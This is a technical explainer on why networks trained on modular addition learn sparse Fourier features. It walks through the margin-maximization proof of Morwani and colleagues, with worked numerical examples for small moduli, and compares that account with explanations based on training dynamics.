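# Why networks trained on modular addition learn sparse Fourier features: margin maximization and implicit bias

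## Modular addition, Fourier features and the margin of a network

Modular addition is addition in which sums wrap around once they reach a fixed number, called the modulus. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Researchers use modular addition as a test case for neural networks because the whole task fits in a small table, and because networks trained on that table develop a surprisingly regular structure. Their weights start out random and turn into sinusoids, and most neurons end up with a single frequency. Nobody builds this structure in, and many other settings of the weights would give the same answers, so researchers want to explain why training arrives at this one.

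### The task and the network

Let the modulus p be an odd prime. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p−1 and has to output a + b mod p. The full table is the data set of all p² possible pairs, with none held out for testing. Each number enters as a one-hot vector of length p, with a 1 in the position of that number and zeros elsewhere. This encoding doesn't indicate that 3 is next to 4, so any circular order in the weights must come from the table of sums.

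Most of the theory concerns a network with one layer of neurons and no bias terms. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, write it as

f(a,b) = Σᵢ (uᵢ(a) + vᵢ(b))² wᵢ

Neuron i has three weight vectors, uᵢ, vᵢ and wᵢ, each with p entries. Since the inputs are one-hot, the neuron selects entry a of uᵢ and entry b of vᵢ. It adds the two, squares the sum and multiplies wᵢ by the result. The network sums the resulting vectors over all neurons to get p outputs, one for each candidate answer c, and its answer is the candidate with the largest output. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the correct output increases relative to the wrong ones.

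The square activation is a simplification. Practical networks more often use ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Sinusoids appear with ReLU too, but *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) reports that squaring gives much purer ones. Squaring also makes the mathematics far easier.

### What "sparse in frequency" means

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of p numbers as a sum of p waves. For a vector v, the coefficient of wave j is

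v̂(j) = Σₖ v(k) e^(−2πijk/p)

where k runs from 0 to p−1. It is a complex number whose size gives the strength of the wave and whose angle gives its phase, that is, how far the wave is shifted along. When v is real, the coefficients at j and p−j are mirror images of each other, so they count as one frequency. That leaves (p−1)/2 frequencies, labelled ζ = 1, 2, …, (p−1)/2, plus the constant part at j = 0.

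When p = 5, there are two frequencies. The vector (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31) lists the values of cos(2πk/5), and its transform is (0, 2.5, 0, 0, 2.5). The only nonzero coefficients are at j = 1 and its mirror image j = 4, which together represent the single frequency ζ = 1, so this vector is as sparse in frequency as a vector can be. The one-hot vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) has transform (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), so it contains every wave in equal strength. Moving the 1 to another position changes the angles of the coefficients but not their sizes.

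Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, score this by the share of a vector's squared norm, excluding the constant component, that lies at its strongest frequency. A pure cosine scores 1, and a one-hot vector scores 2/(p−1), which is one half for p = 5 and less than 2 percent for p = 113.

### How cosines can add

Sinusoids are useful here because of one identity. For any frequency ζ, the answer a + b mod p is the value of c that maximizes

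cos(2πζ(a+b−c)/p)

If c is the right answer, a+b−c is a multiple of p and the cosine equals 1. For any other c, the product ζ(a+b−c) is not a multiple of p, because p is prime, and the cosine falls short of 1. Here are the values for p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, where the right answer is 2:

| c | ζ = 1 | ζ = 2 | sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
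| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

Either frequency alone picks the right answer, but using both widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones, because the waves both peak at c = 2 and cancel everywhere else. The wider gap matters a great deal when the modulus is larger. For p = 113, a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the closest wrong answer a score of 0.998.

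A squared neuron can produce this cosine. Suppose its weights are u(a) = cos(2πζa/p + θᵤ), v(b) = cos(2πζb/p + θᵥ) and w(c) = cos(2πζc/p + θ_w). A neuron of this kind, with all three vectors sinusoids of the same frequency, is a single-frequency neuron. Its square contains the product 2u(a)v(b). Multiplying that by w(c) gives, among other terms,

½ cos(2πζ(a+b−c)/p + θᵤ + θᵥ − θ_w)

The unwanted shift vanishes when θ_w = θᵤ + θᵥ, a condition called phase alignment. The remaining terms depend on the neuron's phases, so they can cancel across several neurons with the same frequency but different phases. Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives explicit periodic weights for such a network, and these weights solve the task only for suitable phases.

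Trained networks turned out to do much the same thing. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a one-layer transformer, a small network of the kind used in language models, trained on 30 percent of the pairs for p = 113. It showed grokking: it fitted its training pairs early but only got unseen pairs right after some 10,000 further passes through the data. The transformer turned each input into sines and cosines at a handful of frequencies, combined them into the sine and cosine of the summed angle, and from these computed cos(2πζ(a+b−c)/p) for each candidate c. A weighted sum of five such cosines accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the outputs. For 433 of the 512 hidden neurons, a simple formula in one frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variance. To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed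 from the hidden layer the directions that carry these frequencies, and the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing at random. When they instead removed all the other frequencies from the outputs, the loss dropped by 70 percent.

Researchers still describe the computation in these terms, as in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026). Not every architecture combines the sinusoids in the same way. Edelman and colleagues point to a variant, which Zhong and colleagues named the pizza algorithm, that also starts from sinusoids of the inputs. The sinusoids therefore need explaining more than any particular way of combining them.

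### A network that solves the task without sinusoids

A network of squared neurons can add without Fourier features. A construction in the appendix of Morwani and colleagues' paper memorizes the addition table with 2p² neurons, two for each pair of inputs. This addresses a worry that Edelman and colleagues raise about their own simplified network, that it might have no other way to add, which would leave nothing to explain.

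Take the pair (3, 4) with p = 5 again. Its two neurons, here called the plus neuron and the minus neuron, have these weights:

- In both neurons, u has a 1 at position 3 and zeros elsewhere.
- At position 4, v has a 1 in the plus neuron and a −1 in the minus neuron.
- At position 2, the right answer, w has ¼ in the plus neuron and −¼ in the minus neuron.

On the input (3, 4), the plus neuron computes (1 + 1)² = 4 and adds 4 × ¼ = 1 to output 2. The minus neuron computes (1 − 1)² = 0 and adds nothing. On (3, 0), where only the first number matches, both squares equal 1, so the plus neuron adds ¼ and the minus neuron subtracts ¼. The same happens on (1, 4), where only the second number matches, since (0 + 1)² and (0 − 1)² are both 1. On (1, 0), both neurons stay at zero. The pair therefore responds to only one entry of the table. With two neurons for each entry, the network outputs 1 for the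 right answer and 0 for every wrong one, on every input.

Every weight vector in this network is a one-hot vector up to sign and scale, so its Fourier transform has equal magnitude at every frequency. The construction also doesn't rely on the structure of addition, since it can store any table of p² answers, including a random one.

On the full table this network is exactly as accurate as one made of sinusoids. Better performance on unseen pairs cannot explain why trained networks learn sinusoids instead, because there are no unseen pairs. Size might be a reason, since for p = 71 the construction needs 10,082 neurons, two per entry, and Morwani and colleagues trained networks with 500. But fitting the data does not force the neurons in a network of any width to be pure sinusoids. If a network gets every input right by some positive gap, it still does after a small enough random change to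 all its weights, and that change puts a little of every frequency into every neuron.

Wang and colleagues point out that Fourier features can represent modular addition, but training won't necessarily find them. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) gives starting weights from which a single ReLU neuron, trained on the full table, stops with its strength spread evenly over all frequencies. A single neuron cannot learn the table anyway, so we can infer little from this about wide networks, but it does show that gradient training on this task doesn't always produce sinusoids.

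### Scale, margin and norm

Accuracy doesn't distinguish the sinusoidal network from the memorizing one, so we need another measure. A natural candidate is how far a network scores the correct answer above the wrong ones, relative to the size of its weights. We need three definitions to make this precise.

Multiplying all the weights in the network by λ > 0 multiplies (u(a) + v(b))² by λ² and w by λ, so it multiplies every output by λ³. A network whose outputs are multiplied by λ^ν is called homogeneous of degree ν, so this network is homogeneous of degree 3. Scaling up the weights doesn't change which output is largest, so the network's answers stay the same.

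A network's margin on one example is the correct output minus the highest wrong output, and its overall margin is the smallest of these over all the examples. If the overall margin is positive, every answer is right. In a network that is homogeneous of degree 3, doubling the weights multiplies the margin by eight without changing any answer, so the margin alone is a poor measure for comparing networks. The normalized margin corrects for this by scaling the weights to norm 1. For a network of degree 3, it equals the margin divided by the cube of the norm of the weights.

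This leaves the choice of norm, meaning the measure of the total size of the weights. Morwani and colleagues mostly use the L2,3 norm. First find the Euclidean length ℓᵢ of each neuron, from all the entries of uᵢ, vᵢ and wᵢ together. Then combine the lengths as

(ℓ₁³ + ℓ₂³ + … + ℓₘ³)^(1/3)

where m is the number of neurons. The ordinary Euclidean norm would use squares and a square root.

We can treat the plus and minus neurons above as a complete network with (3, 4) as its only input. The correct output is 1 and the others are 0, so the margin is 1. Each neuron has squared length 1 + 1 + 1/16 = 2.06, so its length is 1.44 and its cubed length is 2.96. The two cubed lengths sum to 5.92, so the L2,3 norm is the cube root of 5.92, or 1.81, and the normalized margin is 1/5.92 = 0.17. Doubling every weight raises the margin to 8 and the cubed norm to 47.4, so the ratio stays at 0.17.

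Rebalancing the weights does change the normalized margin, even when the network still computes exactly the same function. Suppose every nonzero entry has size 0.63, which makes u and v smaller and w larger. The plus neuron now contributes (0.63 + 0.63)² × 0.63 = 1, so the outputs are the same as before. But each cubed length drops to 1.30, so the normalized margin rises to 0.38.

The full memorizing network, balanced in this way, has p² such pairs of neurons and a margin of 1, so its normalized margin is about 0.38/p². For p = 71, the maximum normalized margin for networks of this form is about six times as high.

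The cubes in the L2,3 norm match the degree of the network. Replacing one neuron with two copies, each with its weights divided by 2^(1/3), leaves the output and the L2,3 norm unchanged but raises the Euclidean norm. A limit on the L2,3 norm therefore gives no preference between one neuron and several smaller copies of it, while a limit on the Euclidean norm favours fewer, larger neurons. Edelman and colleagues call the L2,3 norm the "natural" one for squared neurons, but standard training methods do not penalize it.

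### Two explanations

Morwani and colleagues look for the cause of the Fourier features in the final network. Once the network gets every answer right, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss further, so no finite set of weights minimizes the loss. A small penalty on the norm of the weights stops this growth. Wei and colleagues proved in 2019 that as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the normalized margin of the network that minimizes the penalized loss approaches the largest possible value. Morwani and colleagues prove that on the full addition table, every network with the largest normalized margin under the L2,3 norm consists of single-frequency neurons. There is also some reason to expect large margins without a penalty, since Lyu and Li showed in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) that, under certain assumptions, a smoothed version of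 the normalized margin never decreases during training.

The rival explanation begins at the start of training, when a random weight vector contains every frequency in some amount. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, show that while the weights are small, each frequency inside a neuron grows independently of the others, and grows faster the larger it already is and the better its phases are aligned. A frequency that starts with an advantage in size or alignment therefore soon becomes much larger than the rest. He and colleagues object that the margin argument relies on a non-standard penalty and describes the landscape of possible solutions rather than how training moves through it.

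Their network uses the same input vector for a and b. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, gives each neuron three separate vectors and a square activation, which is nearly the network of Morwani and colleagues. It divides training into two stages. The neurons first acquire their frequencies, and then only their scale changes, which increases the margin. If real training follows that order, the sinusoids form before margin maximization begins.

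The two explanations differ most clearly in the role of the starting weights. A maximum margin is a property of the trained network, regardless of how training reached it, and the theorem does not determine which neuron has which frequency. In the other explanation, the random starting weights determine each neuron's frequency, and in a network with few neurons, a frequency that has no initial advantage in any neuron may never appear.

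## The case for margin maximization: one frequency in each neuron

Edelman and colleagues explain the sinusoids using the theorem about maximum-margin networks that Morwani and colleagues prove (their Theorem 7).

The theorem applies to the squared network with at least 4(p−1) neurons, on the full table, with the L2,3 norm as the measure of size. Under these conditions the largest possible normalized margin is

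γ* = √(2/27) / (√p (p−1))

Every network that reaches this value has two properties:

- Each neuron is a single-frequency neuron with phase alignment, and its three cosines have the same amplitude.
- Each of the (p−1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

For p = 7, γ* is 0.0171, so a maximum-margin network needs an L2,3 norm of 3.88 to reach a margin of 1, while the memorizing network with balanced weights needs 5.03. The gap widens for larger moduli, because γ* shrinks roughly as 1/p^1.5 and the memorizing network's normalized margin shrinks as 1/p².

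### Proving that a margin is the largest possible

For p = 7, the smallest width the theorem covers is 24 neurons. Such a network has 504 weights, and its overall margin is the smallest of 49 margins, one for each input pair. The pair with the smallest margin can change as the weights change, so setting derivatives to zero helps little. Morwani and colleagues instead derive a lower bound and an upper bound on γ*.

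Lower bounds on the maximum normalized margin are easy to get, since any network we can write down provides one. For an upper bound, we assign the examples nonnegative weights that sum to 1 and take the weighted average of a network's margins. The network's overall margin is its smallest margin on any example, so it can't be larger than this average. For example, if no network of norm 1 has an average above 2, then no network of norm 1 has an overall margin above 2.

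In symbols, with q standing for the weights on the examples,

γ* = max over networks of (min over q of the average margin) ≤ min over q of (max over networks of the average margin)

The equality holds because the q that makes a network's average smallest puts all the weight on its worst example. The inequality holds for any quantity that depends on two choices. It does not guarantee that the two sides meet, as we can see by imagining that only three networks of norm 1 exist and that the data set has two examples:

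| Network | Margin on example 1 | Margin on example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 |

With equal weights on the examples, A and B average 1.5 and C averages 2, so no network can have an overall margin above 2. C's overall margin is 2, so C is the best. Putting all the weight on example 1 gives an upper bound of 3, which is valid but too loose to show that C is best. Now suppose that C's margins were 1 and 1. C would still have the largest overall margin, but we could not prove it this way, because A or B would average at least 1.5 whatever weights we chose.

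The proof therefore needs what Morwani and colleagues call a "certificate pair", a network and a set of weights on the examples that together meet two conditions. First, no other network of norm 1 can have a higher average margin under those weights. Second, the weights must fall only on examples where the chosen network's margin is smallest, so that its average margin equals its overall margin. No network of norm 1 can then have a larger overall margin than the chosen one.

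Classical theorems guarantee such a pair when the quantity is linear in both choices. A network's output is cubic in its weights, so these theorems don't apply, and Morwani and colleagues have to find the pair themselves. For the weights on the examples, they guess that all p² input pairs should count equally. The table's symmetry makes this a natural guess. Adding 1 to every a and shifting the answers to match gives the same table back, so no input pair is special. A bad choice of weights couldn't produce a false theorem, because it would only give an upper bound that no network reaches, leaving the proof incomplete.

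### From whole networks to single neurons

The remaining step is to find the networks with the highest average margin over the table. When there are only two possible answers, it is enough to find the best single neuron and build the network from copies of it. This works because each output is a sum over neurons and the margin is one output minus the other, so each neuron contributes separately to the margin.

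With more than two answers, the margins of single neurons don't always add up to the margin of the network. The margin is the right answer's output minus the highest wrong output, and which wrong output is highest depends on all the neurons together. Suppose there is one right answer and two wrong ones, A and B. One neuron adds 2 to the right answer, 1 to A and 0 to B. Another adds 2 to the right answer, 0 to A and 1 to B. Each neuron alone has a margin of 1, so their margins sum to 2. Together they produce outputs of 4, 1 and 1, so the network's margin is 3.

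Morwani and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the highest wrong output with a weighted average of all the wrong outputs, which gives the class-weighted margin. In the example, with equal weights on A and B, each neuron has a class-weighted margin of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the two add up to 3, as they should.

An average is never larger than the maximum, so the class-weighted margin is never smaller than the ordinary margin, and any upper bound on it is also an upper bound on the ordinary margin. The two margins are equal when every wrong answer that carries weight is tied for the highest wrong output, which Morwani and colleagues call condition C.1. The condition holds for the two neurons together, since A and B both end up at 1, but for neither neuron alone. For the addition table, Morwani and colleagues give each of the p−1 wrong answers the same weight, 1/(p−1), which is another guess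 that the rest of the proof has to justify.

Now define a neuron's score as its average class-weighted margin over the full table, as if it were the only neuron in the network. Scaling a neuron's weights by ℓ multiplies its score by ℓ³. Let S be the highest score that any neuron of length 1 can have. If the network's neurons have lengths ℓ₁, …, ℓₘ, its average class-weighted margin is at most

S (ℓ₁³ + ℓ₂³ + … + ℓₘ³)

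The sum in brackets is the cube of the L2,3 norm, so for a network of norm 1 the bound is S. A network reaches this bound if and only if every neuron with nonzero weights has the highest possible score for its length. The lengths can take any values whose cubes sum to 1, so we can combine optimal neurons in any proportions without lowering the average. Morwani and colleagues prove this as Lemma 5.

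For any network of norm 1 we now have a chain of inequalities:

overall margin ≤ average margin ≤ average class-weighted margin ≤ S

Everything that depends on the whole network is to the left of S, and S involves a single neuron. For p = 7, this reduces the problem from 504 weights to 21.

### The score of one neuron

By definition, a neuron's score is the average over all a and b of

(u(a) + v(b))² × (w(a+b) − average of the other entries of w)

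where a+b means the sum mod p. Adding a constant to every entry of w raises all the outputs by the same amount and has no effect on the score, so we can assume that the entries of w sum to zero. The entries other than w(a+b) then sum to −w(a+b), and the second factor becomes w(a+b) × p/(p−1).

Expanding the square gives u(a)² + v(b)² + 2u(a)v(b). In the average, the term u(a)² contributes nothing. To see this, hold a fixed and let b run through all p values. The sum a+b then takes every value exactly once, and w averages to zero over those values. The term v(b)² drops out in the same way. That leaves

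score = 2p/(p−1) × average of u(a) v(b) w(a+b)

The squared terms cancel only on average. They still affect the neuron's output on individual inputs, so constructing the network that completes the proof requires handling them separately.

To bring in the frequencies, write each vector as a sum of its waves, for example u(a) = (1/p) Σⱼ û(j) e^(2πija/p). Multiplying the three sums produces a term for every combination of a wave j from u, a wave k from v and a wave l from w. Its dependence on the inputs is

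e^(2πi(j+l)a/p) × e^(2πi(k+l)b/p)

As a runs over all its values, the factor with a in it goes evenly round a circle and averages to zero, unless j + l is a multiple of p. The same goes for b and k + l. The only combinations left are those with j = k = −l, and the score becomes

score = 2/((p−1)p²) × Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j)

with the sum over all j except 0. The term for j = 0 is missing because ŵ(0) is the sum of the entries of w, which is zero.

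In this formula, a frequency contributes only if it is present in all three vectors, so the frequencies within a neuron have to match. If u is a pure cosine of frequency 1 and v is a pure cosine of frequency 2, every term in the sum contains a zero and the neuron's score is 0, whatever w is. But matching alone doesn't limit a neuron to one frequency, because all three vectors could share the same mixture of ten frequencies, and each would contribute.

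### Phases, amplitudes and a single frequency

Since the weights are real numbers, the Fourier coefficients at j and −j are complex conjugates, so their terms in the sum combine into one real term per frequency:

score = 4/((p−1)p²) × Σ |û(j)| |v̂(j)| |ŵ(j)| cos(θᵤ(j) + θᵥ(j) − θ_w(j))

The sum now runs over the frequencies 1 to (p−1)/2, and θᵤ(j) is the phase of û(j). Changing a phase shifts a wave without changing its strength, so the weight vectors keep the same length. In an optimal neuron, the cosine must therefore equal 1 at every frequency the neuron uses, which means θ_w = θᵤ + θᵥ, a condition called phase alignment. If θ_w is off by 60 degrees, the cosine is ½ and the frequency contributes half as much.

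The amplitudes do cost length. By Plancherel's theorem, the squared sizes of a vector's p Fourier coefficients sum to p times the vector's squared length. For a neuron of length 1, the squared sizes over all three vectors therefore sum to p. The outline in the body of Morwani and colleagues' paper has 1 instead of p here, but the full proof in the appendix has p, and only p gives the stated value of γ*. Each frequency accounts for two coefficients, at j and −j, so if we write

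z(j) = |û(j)|² + |v̂(j)|² + |ŵ(j)|²

for the power at frequency j, the powers of all the frequencies together can be at most p/2. An optimal neuron puts nothing into the constant components, which use up length without adding to the score.

Suppose first that we have decided how much power a frequency gets and only have to divide it among u, v and w. By the inequality of quadratic and geometric means,

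|û(j)| |v̂(j)| |ŵ(j)| ≤ (z(j)/3)^(3/2)

with equality only when the three amplitudes are equal. If the power is 3, for example, an equal division gives three amplitudes of 1 and a product of 1. Squared amplitudes of 2, ½ and ½ also add up to 3, but their product is only 0.71. The memorizing network's normalized margin rose for the same reason when we made the nonzero entries of u, v and w equal in size.

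The last step is to divide the power among the frequencies. With the best phases and amplitudes, the score is proportional to the sum of z(j)^(3/2), where z(j) is the power at frequency j. If the exponent were 1, every division would give the same score. Because it is larger than 1, doubling a frequency's power multiplies its contribution by 2.83, so the score is highest when all the power is in one frequency.

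To make this precise, let r be the share of the total p/2 at the strongest frequency. Every share x is at most r, so x^(3/2) = x√x ≤ x√r. The shares add up to at most 1, so their 3/2 powers add up to at most √r. A neuron's score is therefore at most √r times what it would be with all its power at one frequency, and it can match that score only if r = 1. Morwani and colleagues reach the same conclusion using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality at this step.

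The best neuron therefore has |û(ζ)| = |v̂(ζ)| = |ŵ(ζ)| = √(p/6) at one frequency ζ and zero at all the others. Transforming back gives three cosines with amplitude √(2/(3p)). Its score is

S = 4/((p−1)p²) × (p/6)^(3/2) = √(2/27) / (√p (p−1))

which is the value of γ* in the theorem. The frequency ζ does not appear in this value, so all (p−1)/2 frequencies are equally good, and the choice of θᵤ and θᵥ is free as well.

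There is a useful check on this formula. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, carried the derivation through for sums of k numbers, with the kth power as the activation. They found a maximum margin of

2(k!) / ((2k+2)^((k+1)/2) (p−1) p^((k−1)/2))

Setting k = 2 gives 4/(6^1.5 (p−1)√p), and 4/6^1.5 is the same number as √(2/27).

The same sum over frequencies also appears in a theory of training that does not use margins. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes how networks with very small starting weights learn. Its central quantity is the "utility" of a neuron whose weights are still close to zero. These weights turn towards the direction of highest utility before they grow. For modular addition with one-hot inputs, the initial utility is (p−1)/p times the score above, so the same single-frequency neurons maximize both.

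While all the outputs are near zero, the network gives every answer about the same probability, so reducing the loss means raising the correct output relative to the average of the others. This difference is the class-weighted margin with equal weights. Finding single-frequency neurons in a trained network is therefore not, by itself, evidence that margin maximization produced them.

### The numbers for p = 7

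With p = 7 there are three frequencies, and a neuron of length 1 has a total power of 3.5 to divide among them. The table gives the scores for some ways of doing this. In the top four rows, the phases are aligned and the three vectors have equal amplitudes at each frequency.

| Neuron | Power at the three frequencies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One frequency | 3.5, 0, 0 | 0.0171 |
| Two frequencies, 90 and 10 percent | 3.15, 0.35, 0 | 0.0152 |
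| Two frequencies, equal | 1.75, 1.75, 0 | 0.0121 |
| Three frequencies, equal | 1.17, 1.17, 1.17 | 0.0099 |
| One-hot, from the memorizing network | 1, 1, 1 | 0.0079 |

We can also compare one frequency with two equal ones without the general formula. Splitting the squared length equally between two frequencies divides each amplitude by √2. Each frequency contributes a product of three amplitudes, so its contribution falls by a factor of 2√2 ≈ 2.83. The two contributions add up to 2/2.83, or about 71 percent, of the neuron's score with one frequency.

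The one-hot neuron scores lower than the neuron with three equal frequencies because it also has a constant component, which takes up one seventh of its squared length. Every neuron in the memorizing network has this score. Since the network also has the same margin on every example and the same output for every wrong answer, its normalized margin is 0.0079 too. It meets every requirement for reaching γ* except that its neurons don't have the highest possible score.

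To check the top row directly, take ζ = 1 and set all the phases to zero. The amplitude is √(2/21) = 0.309, so each of the three vectors is

(0.309, 0.192, −0.069, −0.278, −0.278, −0.069, 0.192)

The squared entries of u, v and w each sum to ⅓, so the whole neuron has length 1. Over the 49 pairs, the product cos(2πa/7) cos(2πb/7) cos(2π(a+b)/7) averages ¼. The average of 2u(a)v(b)w(a+b) is therefore 2 × 0.309³ × ¼ = 0.0147, and multiplying by 7/6 gives 0.0171.

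This neuron's average equals γ*, but the neuron does not solve the task. On the input (1, 1), the sum of its two input weights is 0.385, which squares to 0.148. The neuron adds 0.148 × (−0.069) = −0.010 to the right answer, 2, and 0.148 × 0.309 = 0.046 to the wrong answer 0, so its margin on this pair is −0.056. A high average score only makes a neuron eligible for a maximum-margin network. The overall margin can reach the average only when several such neurons are combined so that their errors offset one another.

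### Why this holds for every maximum-margin network

So far S is only an upper bound on γ*. To finish the certificate, Morwani and colleagues construct a network of 4(p−1) optimal neurons that has the same margin on every input pair and the same output for every wrong answer. For this network, all the inequalities in the chain

overall margin ≤ average margin ≤ average class-weighted margin ≤ S

are equalities, so its overall margin is S, and γ* = S.

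The existence of one such network lets us describe all the others. Take any network of norm 1 with overall margin γ*. Both ends of its chain of inequalities equal γ*, so every quantity in between does too. In particular, its average class-weighted margin equals S, which is possible only if every neuron with nonzero weights has the highest score for its length. By the single-neuron calculation, each of those neurons consists of three cosines with the same frequency, equal amplitudes and aligned phases. This argument applies Lemma 6 of Morwani and colleagues to the addition table.

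The certificate proves that no network without Fourier structure can tie with the sinusoidal network for the largest margin, because the upper bound applies to all networks at once and shows where each of them would lose margin. Proving only that one sinusoidal network has the largest margin would leave open the possibility of such a tie.

The other equalities give constraints on the whole network that do not follow from the calculation for a single neuron. Since the overall margin equals the average over the whole table, a maximum-margin network has the same margin on every pair of inputs. Since the ordinary and class-weighted margins are equal, all p−1 wrong answers receive the same output.

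The chain also applies to networks that fall a little short of the maximum margin, which matters because training only approaches a limit. If a network has 99 percent of the maximum normalized margin, the scores of its neurons, each scaled to length 1, must average at least 99 percent of S when weighted by the cube of each neuron's original length. A score is at most √r times S, so a neuron with 99 percent of the top score has at least 98 percent of its squared length at a single frequency. A network close to the maximum margin therefore consists mostly of nearly pure neurons. The exceptions can be neurons with very small weights, which hardly affect the average whatever their shape.

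### What each step assumes

The equal weights on the examples and on the wrong answers are choices made within the proof, not assumptions about the data or training. Any other weights would also have given a valid upper bound. The proof does rely on assumptions, but they enter at other steps.

The width matters only for completing the certificate. With fewer than 4(p−1) neurons, S is still an upper bound, but perhaps no network reaches it. If none does, the best available network has some slack in the chain, and the argument no longer shows that its neurons are pure. The construction uses 4(p−1) neurons, but a better one might need fewer. Li and colleagues give a general requirement that reduces to the same number for two inputs, and they remark that it may not be the tightest possible. As Memana points out, the theorem does not cover a network with a single neuron, so the counterexample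 with one ReLU neuron does not contradict it. Calculating S finds the neuron with the best average score, which is a different problem from training one neuron on its own.

We can split the network into neurons only if its output is a plain sum over neurons, each neuron has its own weights, and all the neurons are homogeneous of the same degree. A transformer violates the second condition because its hidden neurons share one table of input vectors, so we can't scale one neuron's input weights without affecting the rest.

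The Fourier formula depends on the full table and on the square activation. If some pairs are missing, a and b no longer run through their values independently, and products of different frequencies don't average to exactly zero. This is another reason the theorem doesn't cover the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which was trained on 30 percent of the pairs. The formula also relies on expanding the activation into two squares and a product, which isn't possible with ReLU. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, note that nobody has an exact solution for two-layer ReLU networks. They use the cosines from the square-activation network as a template, and find that the strongest frequency in each neuron of a trained ReLU network follows it closely, including the relation between the phases.

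The modulus has to be odd so that j and −j are different for every nonzero j. The single-neuron calculation doesn't require it to be prime.

The three amplitudes are equal because we measure a neuron by its Euclidean length, which treats u, v and w alike. If we counted the entries of w double, the optimal w would be smaller than u and v, but the neuron would still have a single frequency. The single-frequency result is more robust because it depends only on the exponent 3/2, which arises because three amplitudes multiply while the constraint limits their squares.

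The cubes in the L2,3 norm affect how neurons combine, not what each one looks like. Under the Euclidean norm, a network with the highest average class-weighted margin would still contain only optimal neurons. But it would put all its norm into one neuron, because the Euclidean norm favours fewer, larger neurons. A single neuron misclassifies some inputs, so the certificate could not be completed this way.

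## The case for margin maximization: every frequency in the network

To complete the proof, Morwani and colleagues need a network that reaches the upper bound S. They build it from optimal neurons, which have the highest possible score for their length, and choose the phases so that the errors of different neurons cancel.

### Eight neurons for each frequency

Fix a frequency ζ and write A, B and C for the angles 2πζa/p, 2πζb/p and 2πζc/p. We want the network to give each candidate answer c the score cos(A+B−C). The angle-addition formulas split this into four products:

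cos(A+B−C) = cos A cos B cos C − sin A sin B cos C + sin A cos B sin C + cos A sin B sin C

Two squared neurons together can compute a pure product, which one alone can't, because (x+y)² − (x−y)² = 4xy. For the product cos A cos B cos C, the first neuron has all its phases at zero and computes (cos A + cos B)² cos C. The second has the signs of v and w flipped and computes −(cos A − cos B)² cos C. Their sum is 4 cos A cos B cos C, because the squared terms cancel.

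The other three products work the same way, since a sine is a cosine shifted by 90 degrees. These are the phases (θᵤ, θᵥ, θ_w) in degrees:

| Product | One neuron | The other neuron |
|---|---|---|
| cos A cos B cos C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 180, 180 |
| −sin A sin B cos C | 90, −90, 0 | 90, 90, 180 |
| sin A cos B sin C | −90, 0, −90 | −90, 180, 90 |
| cos A sin B sin C | 0, −90, −90 | 0, 90, 90 |

Every neuron in the table satisfies θᵤ + θᵥ = θ_w. If all the cosines also have the same amplitude β, all eight neurons are optimal, and their sum is 4β³ cos(A+B−C). Eight neurons for each of the (p−1)/2 frequencies make 4(p−1) neurons, which is the width in the theorem.

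On the input (1, 1) with p = 7, the neuron with frequency 1 and all phases zero added 0.046 to the wrong answer 0 and subtracted 0.010 from the right answer 2. Adding the other seven neurons of frequency 1 at the same size raises output 2 to 0.118 and lowers output 0 to −0.026. The highest wrong outputs are now 1 and 3, both at 0.073, so the eight neurons together get this input right.

The group isn't yet a maximum-margin network, because the wrong answers don't tie. Output 5 is −0.106, far below outputs 1 and 3.

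### Adding up the frequencies

Including all the frequencies fixes this. At the right answer, every cosine equals 1, so the sum over frequencies is (p−1)/2.

For a wrong answer c, d = a+b−c is not a multiple of p. The values cos(2πζd/p) for ζ from 0 to p−1 are then the horizontal coordinates of p points spaced evenly around a circle, so they sum to zero. The term for ζ = 0 is 1, so the other p−1 terms sum to −1. Since ζ and p−ζ give the same cosine, this counts each frequency twice, and the sum over frequencies is −1/2.

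The value is −1/2 for every wrong answer and every input pair. The wrong answers therefore tie, and the margin of the right answer is p/2 for every input pair, as the certificate requires.

The displayed formula in Morwani and colleagues' proof has 0 instead of −1/2 for the wrong answers. Li and colleagues repeat this slip in their version for longer sums, while He and colleagues give the correct value. The slip doesn't affect the theorem, because the proof only requires that the wrong outputs be equal and that the margin be the same on every pair.

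It does matter if we want to check the size of the margin. Each group contributes 4β³ times its cosine, so the margin is 4β³ × p/2 = 2pβ³. Each neuron has length β√(3p/2), so the cube of the L2,3 norm is 4(p−1)(3p/2)^(3/2) β³. Dividing gives

p / (2(p−1)(3p/2)^(3/2)) = √(2/27) / (√p (p−1))

which is exactly γ*. With 0 for the wrong answers, the lead would be only (p−1)/2, and for p = 7 the network would appear to fall 14 percent short of the bound.

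### Fewer neurons, and shared weights

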